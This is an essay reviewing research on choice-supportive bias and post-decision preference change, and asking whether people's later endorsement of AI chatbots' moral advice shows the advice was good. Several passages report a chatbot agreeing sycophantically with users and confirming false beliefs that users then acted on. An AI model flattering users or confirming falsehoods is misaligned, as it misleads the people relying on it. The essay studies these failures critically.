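# Choice-supportive bias, post-decision dissonance and later endorsement of AI moral advice

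## What later endorsement is meant to show and how a decision can produce it

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to think better of a decision after making it than while making it, and to remember the chosen option as better than it was. One long-standing explanation is post-decision dissonance, the discomfort said to follow a choice because the rejected option had merits and the chosen one has faults. A person can relieve that discomfort by concluding that the choice was a good one. Psychologists developed these ideas mostly by studying small choices between goods, but the same ideas bear on moral advice from AI chatbots. People now ask chatbots what they ought to do, and some who act on the answer later say they did right. The more of that approval the decision itself produced, the less it reveals about the advice.

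In a hypothetical case, a nurse discovers that a colleague on her ward gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient came to no lasting harm, the colleague is careful and well liked, and a formal report could have serious consequences for him. The nurse cannot decide whether to report the error. She describes the situation to a chatbot, which advises her to report it and gives some reasons, and she does. Six months later she says that she was right to report it.

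Her statement is a later endorsement, meaning a person's judgement, some time after acting, that the decision was right. It differs from a rating of the chatbot's answer on the day because it is strictly about her decision, not the chatbot. A chatbot that advised reporting every error, whatever the facts, would have led her to the same decision. So "I was right to report" does not by itself show that "the advice was good", though people easily infer one from the other.

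### Why later approval looks like a check on moral advice

Anyone can check a drug dose against a pharmacy reference, but no similar reference exists for whether the nurse should report her colleague. A hospital rule may settle what her employer expects, but not whether she ought to have spoken to her colleague first. The consequences do not settle the matter either. If the ward changes how it labels the drug and the colleague resigns, two people can agree on both facts and still disagree about what she owed him and what she owed future patients.

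With no agreed answer to check the advice against, her own later judgement can seem like the best check available. After six months, she knows things that neither she nor the chatbot's developer could have known when she decided. She is no longer under the pressure of the moment, and she has lived with the result. Relying on her judgement also leaves the verdict with the person who made the decision, which will appeal to a company that does not want to impose its own morality on its users.

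At least one large AI developer, Anthropic, appeals to a standard of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic intends for its Claude models, counts a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is of a kind the person would "endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills.

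This standard differs from what the nurse reported in two ways. It concerns whether she should rely on a chatbot at all, and a person could endorse relying on one while thinking its advice mistaken. It also concerns what someone *would* endorse on reflection, whereas the nurse has reported what she *does* think, possibly without much reflection. But the obvious way to find out what people would endorse is to ask them afterward, so in practice their actual answers are likely to be used in place of the hypothetical ones.

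Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, and classified roughly 38,000 of them, or 6 per cent, as requests for guidance on what the person should do. Ethics was one of nine subject areas. The researchers describe what good guidance is, and how to measure it, as open questions. They suggest interviews because they could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Such interviews would collect statements much like the nurse's.

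There is a decent argument for waiting before asking people whether they endorse AI advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations by two researchers at Anthropic and two from outside the company, note that most of the preference data used to train AI assistants captures short-term preferences. They also found that conversations in which users risked handing over their beliefs, moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A judgement made six months later is at least not swayed by the immediate pleasure of hearing a confident or flattering answer. But over six months, the decision itself can also influence the person who made it.

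### Causes of approval other than good advice

Here, a confound is a cause of later endorsement that can be mistaken for the quality of the advice. At least five are possible in the nurse's case.

She may have leaned towards reporting before she opened the chatbot. If so, her endorsement would express a view she already held, and the advice would have given her little more than reassurance. People often reveal their leaning in how they put the question, and a chatbot's answer can follow it. When Anthropic's researchers used an automatic grader on the guidance conversations, it flagged 9 per cent as sycophantic, meaning that Claude agreed too readily with the person's own view. The figure was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships, where Claude typically had only one side of the story, as the nurse's chatbot did.

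Or the reasons on the screen may have convinced her on the day, and if she has not revisited them since, she will still agree with them at six months. The evidence that AI advice can shift moral judgements is fairly direct, though weaker than it first appears. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, recruited 165 people in Russia to answer eighteen trolley-style moral dilemmas, which typically asked whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Other participants first heard from several confederates on a video call who all gave the same answer, from a supposed AI that gave only its answers, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On twelve of the dilemmas, the scripted answers deliberately went against the prevailing moral view.

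On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the group that heard the confederates scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI with reasons 1.23, and the group that heard the AI without reasons 1.56. Much of the AI's influence seems to have come from its reasons. The index is puzzling, because its reference answers came from the control group and the scripts opposed those answers, yet the researchers read closeness to them as conformity. The "AI" was a set of recordings that a confederate triggered. Participants answered straight away, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone still agreed a week later.

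Output from a real model appears to have a similar effect. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which most people who read ChatGPT-generated advice to sacrifice one person to save five said they agreed with it, and people who read AI advice promoting dishonesty lied more for money. The second finding matters more for the nurse, because if AI advice can lead people to lie for money, being persuaded by it is no sign that the advice was good.

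Persuasion can also continue after the decision. Sharma and colleagues describe users who repeatedly asked Claude for moral verdicts on their relationships, with questions such as "did I handle it correctly". A nurse who asked the same chatbot that question in the third month after the decision might be repeating its answer in the sixth.

Deciding may itself have changed how much she values what she did. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the psychology of how preferences change. It reports that choosing tends to raise people's opinion of what they picked and lower their opinion of what they turned down, mainly when they had only a weak or uncertain preference to begin with. Dissonance and self-perception are the two older explanations. The condition of weak or uncertain preference fits people who ask for moral advice, since someone who was sure that she should report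 would have had little reason to ask. It is less clear whether the effect extends to moral decisions, because the classic experiments had people choose between things they might own or enjoy, with no careers at stake.

Kanwal and Tran also cite research on escalation of commitment, in which people persist too long with a failing course because they have already invested in it. The nurse has made an investment of a kind. If she lost the colleague's friendship over the report, calling the report a mistake would mean saying that she lost the friendship for nothing.

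At six months, her memory may have shifted so that she recalls the colleague's explanation as weaker than it was, or the danger to the patient as greater. She would then be sincerely judging a somewhat easier decision than the one she faced. Asking her how sure she is would not help, because her confidence would come from the same distorted memory.

Her regret may also have faded. Perhaps she lay awake for a fortnight after filing the report, wondering whether she had wrecked a good man's career. Once that worry wore off, she may have been left believing she was right, whether or not she ever resolved it. If she never felt the regret she expected, she may take its absence as a sign that she chose well.

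Her leaning and the chatbot's persuasion were in place by the time she filed the report. Changes in valuation, memory and regret, the main subject here, come afterwards. They are a problem because they do not seem to depend on what the advice was. If the chatbot had advised her to say nothing and she had said nothing, the same processes would now lead her to value her loyalty more, remember the error as smaller, and worry about it less. If so, many people who followed a chatbot that picked its moral advice at random would still approve of the advice, though how many depends on how strong the processes are.

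### When approval counts as evidence

A person's later endorsement of advice is evidence that the advice was good only to the extent that they would have been less likely to endorse it if it had been bad.

Applying it to the nurse means imagining a version of the story in which the advice was plainly poor. Suppose the colleague had already reported his own error that morning, so her report added only a formal complaint against him, and any sensible adviser would have told her to ask him first. If she would be just as likely to say six months later that she was right, then her saying so in the original story is no evidence that the advice was good. If she would probably admit a mistake, her endorsement in the original story is some evidence that it was. In numbers, this comparison is a ratio of two probabilities.

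By this principle, a high approval rate is much weaker evidence of good advice than it seems. A developer might learn that nearly everyone who followed its chatbot's moral advice stands by the decision. That would be reassuring if most people who followed bad advice came to regret it, but it would be almost no evidence if they stood by their decisions too. The developer cannot tell which is true from the approval rate alone.

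A confound makes the nurse's approval weaker evidence of whether the advice was good or bad, because it raises the chance of approval after bad advice and so brings it closer to the chance of approval after good advice. The nurse may still be right. She may have leaned towards reporting because it was the right thing to do, and the chatbot's reasons may have persuaded her because they were good.

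The principle is hard to apply because someone has to know which advice was bad, and the reason for consulting the nurse's later judgement was that no one knew the right answer. The usual solution is to find cases that are clear on other grounds. Sharma and colleagues did a rough version of this. They had AI models classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and looked for signs that users had been harmed by acting on what they read. One sign was regret. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and came back saying they should have trusted their own intuition. Another sign was acting on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, such as a belief in a conspiracy against the user.

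Signs of regretted or otherwise misdirected actions appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The researchers think both figures are probably underestimates. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs of misdirected action received markedly fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of an adopted false belief received more.

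The first result suggests that approval sometimes drops when advice turns out badly, as it must if approval is to be evidence of anything. The result is weaker than it looks, though, because regret was one of the signs used to put conversations in that group, and people who say they regret something seldom press the thumbs-up button. The second result does not have this flaw and is more worrying. These users had acted on something false, most of them went on believing it, and they liked the conversation that had confirmed it. In its summary of the research, Anthropic treats the gap between how people see such exchanges at the time and how they experience them later as a central part of the problem, but the ratings from users with false beliefs show no such gap.

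A thumbs-up is not a later endorsement, and it rates a whole conversation, whereas the nurse was judging one decision. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could detect second thoughts only if users voiced them to Claude in the same exchange. The data would not show whether someone had come to regret or approve of a decision by the sixth month.

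## Do people come to prefer what they have chosen?

The nurse's decision could have raised her opinion of reporting the error only if choosing can change what a person values. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change. Most of the evidence comes from the free-choice paradigm, an experiment in which people rate several options, choose between some of them, and rate them all again. If the chosen option's rating rises and the rejected one's falls, the choice seems to have caused the change.

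### Brehm's experiment

Jack Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) reported the first experiment of this kind, which he ran for his doctorate at the University of Minnesota. He told 225 female students that they were doing research for several manufacturers. Each woman inspected eight new articles worth roughly $15 to $30, including a toaster, a portable radio, a desk lamp and a book of art reproductions, and rated the desirability of each from 1 to 8. Brehm then said that she could keep one as payment, but that to avoid running out of the popular ones he would offer her only two, which he claimed to have picked at random.

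In fact he picked them by looking at her ratings. One was always an article she had rated fairly high, at about 5, 6 or 7. For a hard choice, the other was rated half a point to a point and a half lower, and for an easy choice, two or three points lower. After she chose, Brehm boxed the article, tied the box with string and put it with her belongings, so she would be sure of getting it. At the end he explained the deception, and two or three of the women resented it. Another thirty women received an article as a gift, without choosing.

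All the women then read invented research reports on four articles, which gave a few good and bad points for each. For about half of the choosers, the four included the two they had chosen between. Finally, with everything out of sight, each woman rated all eight articles again.

Brehm added the rise in the chosen article's rating to the fall in the rejected article's rating, a sum researchers now call the spread. If a woman's rating of the toaster she chose goes from 6.0 to 6.3 and her rating of the radio she rejected goes from 5.0 to 4.4, the spread is 0.9 points. Ratings near the ends of a scale tend to drift towards the middle when people rate a second time, so Brehm estimated this drift from the articles that were not on offer and subtracted it.

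Among women who had read nothing about their two articles, the corrected spread averaged 0.92 points after a hard choice and 0.62 after an easy one, a difference that could well be due to chance. Among those who had read about both, it averaged 0.79 after a hard choice and 0.11 after an easy one, a difference that chance explains less easily. Ratings of the gifts did not rise at all, so ownership alone could not explain why ratings of the chosen articles did. Brehm took the results as support for the theory of dissonance that his adviser, Leon Festinger, was then developing. When two options are nearly equal, the rejected one has more in its favour, so the choice should cause more discomfort and give the chooser more reason to revise her opinion.

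Of the 195 women who had a choice, 48 took the article they had rated lower, and Brehm left them out of his main analysis. He checked their ratings, which had moved, if anything, in favour of what they had chosen, and concluded that leaving them out could not explain his results.

### What a choice reveals about earlier preferences

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the free-choice paradigm would produce spread even if choosing had no effect on preferences. Suppose a woman rates the toaster slightly above the radio and then takes the radio. The most likely explanation is that her first ratings did not quite capture what she wanted. If she rated the two again, the radio's rating would probably go up, even if Brehm had never offered her the choice. This kind of spread, the choice-information artefact, appears without any change of preference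 because the choice reveals preferences that the first ratings measured badly.

Chen and Risen assumed that people usually give higher ratings to things they like more, that their choices reflect their preferences better than a coin toss would, and that their ratings are a noisy measure of those preferences. None of these assumptions is controversial, and they claimed to prove that anyone who satisfies all three will show positive spread on average, even if her preferences never change.

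Invented numbers make the proof easier to follow. Suppose a hundred people each rank fifteen art prints, then choose between the two they ranked 7th and 9th. If nobody's taste changes, Chen and Risen reason, the average gap between those two prints would still be two places when everyone ranked all the prints again. Suppose 75 people choose the print they ranked 7th and 25 choose the one they ranked 9th. Because choices track preferences, the 75 must on average like the 7th-ranked print more, relative to the 9th-ranked one, than the 25 do. When they rank again, the average gap must be above two places for the 75 and below two for the 25. If it is three places for the 75, it must be minus one for the 25, who now on average put the print they first ranked 9th ahead, because the average over all hundred is still two.

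The spread is the number of places the chosen print has gained on the rejected one. For the 75, the chosen print's lead grew from two places to three, a gain of one. For the 25, the chosen print went from two places behind to one place ahead, a gain of three. The average spread is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 places, even though no one's tastes have changed.

Let D be the first gap, p the share of people who choose the higher-ranked option, a the later gap among those people, and b the later gap among everyone else. The spread is p(a − D) + (1 − p)(D − b). If the overall average gap stays at D and a is larger than b, a must be above D and b below it, so both terms are positive.

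Brehm's practice of dropping people does not avoid the problem. If he had dropped the 25, he would have been left with 75 people whose gap had grown from two places to three. The control group, which never chose, would still have included both kinds of people, so its average gap would have stayed at two. The difference of one place would have looked like an effect of choosing.

The artefact also predicts Brehm's other main finding, that hard choices produce more spread than easy ones. When one option is rated far above the other, nearly everyone chooses it, so the choice adds little information to the ratings.

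Chen and Risen's clearest illustration uses fruit to rework an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), who studied four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys using stickers and M&Ms. A child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, then picks the apple over the banana. Next she chooses between the banana and the cherry. If rejecting the banana has not changed how she feels about it, it might seem that she should pick it half the time.

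If a child picks an apple over a banana and is then offered the banana or a cherry, she probably did not like all three fruits equally before she chose. There are six possible orders of preference, and her first choice makes the three with banana above apple unlikely. The remaining orders are apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. Banana beats cherry in only one of these, so she should pick the banana about one time in three even if her preferences have not changed. In the experiment, children who had made a first choice picked the rejected item 37 per cent of the time, while children who had simply received an item picked the equivalent one 53 per cent of the time. The 37 per cent is close to what unchanged preferences would produce, though the experimenters read it as a sign that rejecting something makes children like it less.

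### Choosing before and after the second ranking

To measure the artefact in real people, Chen and Risen asked 80 University of Chicago students to rank fifteen postcard-sized art prints, by painters such as Monet and Kandinsky, according to how much they would like to own them. Every student ranked the prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half the students, the early choosers, made this choice after the first ranking and before the second, as in Brehm's procedure. The other half, the late choosers, made it after the second ranking. The choice cannot have caused any change between the late choosers' two rankings, because they had not yet made it and did not know it was coming.

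| Average spread, in places out of fifteen | Early choosers | Late choosers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (40 per group) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| – those who chose the 7th-ranked print | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| – those who chose the 9th-ranked print | 4.17 | 3.36 |
| Second experiment (50 per group) | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| – those who chose the 7th-ranked print | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| – those who chose the 9th-ranked print | 4.18 | 2.00 |

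In the first experiment, the print that the late choosers would later choose had already gained 1.75 places on the one they would reject. The early choosers' spread of 2.20 was not reliably different. Under the usual analyses, the same data would have appeared to show that choosing changes preferences. The early choosers' spread was far above zero, and when Chen and Risen followed Brehm's method, dropping the early choosers who had picked the lower-ranked print and treating all the late choosers as a control group, they found a statistically significant effect of choosing.

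The choices in the first experiment may have been too trivial to cause dissonance, since each student made twelve and expected only one to decide which poster they took home. For the second experiment, Chen and Risen told 100 new students that they would definitely receive the print they chose. The early choosers showed a spread of 1.94 places and the late choosers 0.94. If choosing had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time (p = .06), just above the usual 5% cutoff. Taken at face value, about half of the early choosers' spread was an artefact and the other half was an effect of choosing.

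These experiments are better evidence that the artefact exists than that choosing has no effect. In both, the late choosers' spread was reliably above zero. The estimated effect of choosing itself ranged from half a place to a full place, but each group had only 40 or 50 people, too few to detect a modest effect dependably.

The artefact also undermined conclusions based on who shows spread. One earlier study had found spread in patients with amnesia, which suggested that people need not remember a choice for it to change their preferences. Chen and Risen point out that their late choosers also showed spread without remembering a choice, because they had not made it yet. The objection does not apply to some other dissonance experiments, such as those in which students who freely agreed to write an essay against their own opinion came to share the essay's view. All the students agreed to write,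 so the choice did not separate those already sympathetic to that view from those who were not.

### The error in the proof

Chen and Risen's theorem is false as they stated it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, traced the error to the step that treats the average gap between paired items' ratings as the same in the first and second ratings. Researchers select pairs by the gap in people's first ratings. Those ratings are noisy, so part of a wide gap is likely to be noise, and the gap should shrink on a second rating even if preferences don't change.

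Alós-Ferrer and Shi show this with a small model. Option A is truly worth 1, 2 or 3 to a given person and option B is worth 2, 3 or 4, and any rating can miss the true value by one point in either direction. If someone rates A at 0 and B at 5, A must truly be worth 1 to her and B must be worth 4. The average gap on a second rating will therefore be three points, where Chen and Risen's proof requires five. She will probably choose B, and its lead over A will then have shrunk by two points on average, a spread of minus two. They also show that, for pairs whose first ratings differ by two points, the average spread in this model is negative at every level of noise it allows.

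Chen and Risen partly anticipated this in an appendix, which allows for shrinking gaps by comparing choosers with people who rate twice and never choose. Alós-Ferrer and Shi give a counterexample to that version too, but it requires fairly error-prone choices and a pair in which people generally like one option better from the start.

The theorem does hold when the two first ratings are identical. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove this on slightly different assumptions; the new one is that options with equal ratings are not always equally liked. If a person truly likes one of two tied options more, they will choose it more often than not, and its second rating will on average be higher by the size of the true difference. If that difference is one point and the person chooses the better option 80 per cent of the time, the average spread is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 points. In their simulations the artefact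 was also positive when the first ratings were nearly equal, and it turned negative as the gap widened. On a scale from 1 to 19, the change came at a gap of two points.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that the free-choice paradigm is flawed and that no single experiment of the old kind can establish a change of preference, but they think sixty years of results still have some value. They argue that if the artefact could produce either positive or negative spread, studies that measured only the artefact should often have found negative spread, but researchers almost never found it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because researchers looking for dissonance preferred nearly tied options, which were supposed to cause the most dissonance, and the artefact is positive for such options. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also mention that studies without positive spread may have gone unpublished.

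Chen and Risen's experiments do not depend on their theorem either. The late choosers showed positive spread whether or not the theorem holds. The step in the proof that fails in general also came very close to holding for the art prints. Among all the late choosers, the average gap between the 7th-ranked and 9th-ranked prints shrank by only 0.10 places in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second.

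By then, Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, had shown how closely the artefact can produce the same results as dissonance. They simulated 10,000 experiments on participants whose preferences never changed, using pairs of items with tied ratings for the hard choices. The ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected ones. After a choice between two well-liked items, this was mostly because the rejected item's rating fell, and after a choice between two disliked items, it was mostly because the chosen item's rating rose. Easy choices hardly widened the gap. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, since it should be uncomfortable to turn down something good or to end up with something bad.

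### Experiments that remove the artefact

Researchers have since tried several ways of isolating the real effect. Some have adopted Chen and Risen's comparison of early and late choosers. Izuma and Murayama describe a brain-imaging experiment of this kind that Izuma ran with other colleagues. Ratings spread apart more in the early-choice condition than in the late-choice condition, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward, followed much the same pattern.

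Coppin and colleagues (2014), in *Choice both affects and reflects preferences*, used the same comparison with faces and with smells. Choosing between two similarly pleasant smells robustly made people like the rejected one less. It did not make them like the chosen smell more, and choosing between faces had no effect. In Brehm's data, too, ratings of the rejected article changed more than ratings of the chosen one after a hard choice, at least among the women who had read nothing about the pair. *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes*, a brain-stimulation study, describes the fall in liking for the rejected option as a repeated finding across versions of the paradigm. In uncorrected studies this fall is weak evidence, because Izuma and Murayama's simulated participants showed it too. Coppin's result for smells is more persuasive because it remained after the correction.

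In 2012, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues introduced a different approach, which avoids any direct choice between the two options of interest. A person rates two items, A and B, equally. The experimenters then offer her A alongside something she rated higher, and B alongside something she rated lower. She will probably reject A and choose B without ever comparing the two. If she later rates B above A, the difference should come from having chosen one and rejected the other. Izuma and Murayama noticed that some of the artefact remains, because the main analysis dropped cases in which people chose unexpectedly. When the experimenters kept those cases and counted A as rejected and B as chosen regardless, the effect was still significant. That analysis is evidence that the effect exists, but it cannot be used to measure the effect's size because it labels some items wrongly.

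Other experimenters make people believe they have chosen something when they have not, so that the supposed choice cannot reveal a preference. The results are mixed. Izuma and Murayama report a positive result for holiday destinations, and Johansson and colleagues (2013) found that people became fonder of faces they had initially rejected. But *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no change for pictures of landscapes, though its 44 participants are too few to rule out a small effect.

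Holden (2009), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, reported a mostly null result. He was dissatisfied with experiments like the one behind the fruit example, in which researchers treat items with equal ratings as equally liked, so he asked participants to compare the items directly. When a participant had found one item more attractive than the other, choosing between them did not change preferences. When a participant had found the two equally attractive, there was possibly some weak evidence of a change. Even this evidence could be partly an artefact, because a tie in a direct comparison may still hide a slight preference. *Past decisions do affect future choices* also tries to separate the effect of a choice from the preferences it reveals, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

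Izuma and Murayama pooled four of the properly corrected experiments, including Chen and Risen's two, and found a small but statistically significant average effect (d = 0.26). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, which did not correct for the artefact, gave an average effect of d = 0.61.

### The size of the effect

The largest attempt to settle the question is a meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants in total, that used versions of the free-choice paradigm designed to exclude the artefact. The average effect was d = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They analysed the data in several ways and found no evidence that unpublished failures explained the result.

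The statistic d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. If d were zero, a randomly picked early chooser would show more spread than a randomly picked late chooser half the time. If d were 0.40, this would happen about 61 per cent of the time, assuming that spread follows a bell curve. In Chen and Risen's second experiment the standard deviation was about 2.6 places, so an effect of 0.40 would be roughly one place in a ranking of fifteen, divided between the rise of the chosen print and the fall of the rejected one. They observed almost exactly that difference. With an effect of this size and 50 people per group, an experiment would reach statistical significance only about half the time, so their borderline result is unsurprising.

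The artefact is real, but choosing does appear to make people value the chosen option more, or the rejected one less. The effect is fairly modest and a good deal smaller than researchers once believed. It also varies in important ways that the average doesn't show, such as between smells and faces (Coppin) and between tied and unequal options (Holden).

The corrected experiments described here used art prints, holiday destinations, faces, smells and landscapes. The studies with the most consequential options, such as jobs, are older, and Izuma and Murayama place them among those most vulnerable to the artefact. Moral decisions differ from all of these in more than their stakes, because they concern what a person ought to do rather than what she would like to have. The nurse could have disliked reporting her colleague from start to finish and still thought it right.

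If the effect extends to moral decisions, a shift equivalent to one place in fifteen would be unlikely to persuade someone that a plainly wrong act was right. But when the reasons on each side seem evenly balanced, a small shift could be enough to turn "I couldn't tell" into "I was right to report". This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured how far ratings moved, not whether anyone's overall verdict changed.

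A similar artefact arises among people who follow advice, because some of them, perhaps including the nurse, were leaning towards the recommended option before they asked.

### How long the change lasts

The nurse gave her verdict after six months, while Chen and Risen's students re-ranked their prints within the same visit. The older experiments on duration, which *When Flexibility Is Stable* summarises, covered minutes rather than months and did not correct for the artefact. Frey and colleagues asked people about books immediately after a choice or 3, 10 or 30 minutes later, and found about the same spread each time. Walster asked about jobs and found no change immediately after the choice. After four minutes, ratings had shifted towards the rejected job, which Walster attributed to regret. By fifteen minutes people favoured the chosen job, and by ninety minutes the ratings had returned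 to their starting point. If that sequence were typical, the effect would have disappeared long before anyone interviewed the nurse.

The main evidence for a lasting change comes from an experiment in which 39 undergraduates rated 80 holiday destinations, covered in PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* (2012). Participants rated the destinations again shortly after choosing and about three years later, and the researchers reported that the change had persisted. The researchers tried to control for the artefact by having participants make some of the choices only after the final rating.

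Izuma and Murayama question the evidence for a lasting change on two grounds. First, the control choices were made three years after the choices they were supposed to match. People may have chosen more carefully on one occasion than on the other, or their tastes may have drifted, and either could alter the size of the artefact. Second, the original researchers reported a significant difference between real and control choices for the first-day ratings, but not for the ratings three years later. The lasting change could therefore largely reflect preferences people already had.

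## Why choosing changes what people value

The cause of a change in preference determines whether we should expect it to last six months, or to arise at all in a moral decision like the nurse's. Psychologists have three main explanations, which differ on when the change happens and whether discomfort plays any part in it.

### Discomfort, inference and deliberation

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts clash, as when a woman thinks both "I took the toaster" and "the radio was better made." Her discomfort is greater if the clashing thoughts are important to her, and if they outnumber the thoughts that fit her choice. She can't easily undo the choice, so she changes her opinion of the toaster or the radio. On this view, she does so after committing herself, to relieve the discomfort, and need not have learned anything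 new about either item.

In the 1960s Daryl Bem proposed a rival account, self-perception theory, in which people often learn what they like as an onlooker would, by noticing what they do. Someone who took the toaster can conclude that she must like it without feeling any discomfort. The nurse might likewise think, "I reported him, so I must think errors ought to be reported." This inference would influence her most if she had no settled view beforehand, and less if something outside her, such as an order from the ward manager, explained the act.

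Since both theories predict that people will come to favour what they chose, researchers have tried to tell them apart by looking for signs of the discomfort. In *Does pupil dilation indicate cognitive dissonance and strength of attitude change?*, Fries and Mathôt measured participants' pupils, which widen with arousal, during a blind-choice task. They found no support for the idea that pupil size reflects dissonance. However, they found no spread either, so their participants may have had no dissonance to detect.

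On the deliberation account, people's values change before they choose. In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) suggest that people may be "choosing what they have come to like". A first rating is a rough estimate. Someone who has to pick between two snacks she rated equally will think harder about them and notice things she had overlooked, such as how sweet one of them is. She revises her estimates until she is confident enough to choose.

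Lee and Daunizeau argue that their deliberation account and dissonance theory make opposite predictions about how the spread depends on people's certainty about their first ratings and their confidence in the choice, two things researchers had rarely measured. Someone who is certain that two snacks are equally good faces the worst dilemma, so dissonance theory should predict a large spread. On the deliberation account, she has little reason to reconsider, so the spread should be small. A doubtful choice should cause the most dissonance, so dissonance theory should also predict the most spread there. If people deliberate until they are confident, the largest spread should instead go with the most confident choices.

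They tested this on 123 people, who rated pictures of 108 sweet snacks, said how sure they were of each rating, and chose between pairs. As in Chen and Risen's experiments, some people chose before the second rating and others after it. The spread was 5.03 points for those who chose before and 2.64 for those who chose after, so roughly half of the first group's spread was probably an artefact. In that group, the spread was larger when people had been less sure of their ratings and when they were more confident in their choices, as the deliberation account predicts.

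The choice-information artefact can produce both of these patterns, so they are weaker evidence for deliberation than they look. A person who likes one of two equally rated snacks much more than her ratings show will choose it confidently and also have a large spread. Unsure ratings are likely to be noisier, so the choice adds more information about what the person likes. The patterns therefore support deliberation only to the extent that they are stronger in early choosers than in late ones. Lee and Daunizeau also acknowledge that dissonance theorists had never stated the predictions attributed to them, and might dispute those predictions.

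*Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023) later tested the timing more directly. In the experiment, 178 people recruited online rated snacks, chose between fifty pairs, and rated the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on a picture. Another set a slider for each snack in the pair, and the higher slider counted as the choice. A third set both sliders and then clicked. The ratings people gave while choosing had already spread apart compared with their first ratings, and larger spreads went with faster and more confident choices. Only part of this spread remained in the final ratings.

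This is good evidence that some of the change happens before people report a choice. It doesn't show that the change happens before they decide, because a person can privately choose the crisps and then set the sliders to match.

Lee and Holyoak cite earlier work in which the spread between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options shrank over about ten days, or within fifteen minutes if they did other tasks in between. Part of the spread may serve only to make the choice easier, and so have no use afterwards. This fading adds to the doubt about whether any change in the nurse's opinion of reporting would last six months.

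### What the timing means for later endorsement

If post-decision dissonance raised the nurse's opinion of reporting, that opinion is a rationalisation, and the same discomfort would have raised her opinion of keeping quiet just as much had she chosen that instead. If she formed the opinion while deciding, part of her later endorsement is a conclusion she reached by thinking about the case. That thinking could have led her to reject the advice, so her decision to follow it is some evidence about the quality of the advice. Self-perception is closer to dissonance, since "I did it, so I must believe in it" would lead her to approve of either decision.

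But thinking harder before a choice does not always improve people's judgment. Lee and Holyoak describe experiments by Russo and colleagues in which people received information about their options bit by bit and, once they began to lean towards one option, judged new information as more favourable to it than it was. Researchers have reported similar shifts before the decision in medical, legal and employment choices, some of which are much closer to the nurse's problem than choices between snacks are.

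The chatbot may have given her that first leaning. If it opened with "you should report this" and then gave its reasons, she may have interpreted those reasons, and everything she thought of afterwards, in a way that favoured reporting. Her opinion would then have changed during deliberation, as Lee and Daunizeau describe, but under the influence of the advice. This is an extrapolation from Russo's findings, since nobody in these snack experiments received a recommendation.

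### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

Since the 1960s, most research on dissonance has used the induced-compliance paradigm rather than Brehm's method. Researchers get people to act against their own opinion, usually by writing a short essay for the side they oppose, and then ask for their opinion again. In the standard version, researchers tell some participants that they are free to refuse and simply tell others to write. Those who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so dissonance theorists expect them to change their opinions more.

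Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, the largest dissonance study up to then, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people in each group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40). Experts approved the design and analysis before anyone collected data.

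In nearly all the laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students opposed. Most participants gave their opinion at least a week beforehand. In the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering the rise and wanted arguments in favour of it. They had up to five minutes to write some. The experimenter reminded one group that taking part was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form saying so. The experimenter told a second group to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies that the university might look into.

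After exclusions, the main analysis included 3,822 people. In the averages below, higher numbers mean more freedom, more support for the policy or more conflict.

| | For the policy, free to refuse | For the policy, told to write | Other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Opinion of the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change from earlier opinion | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
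| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

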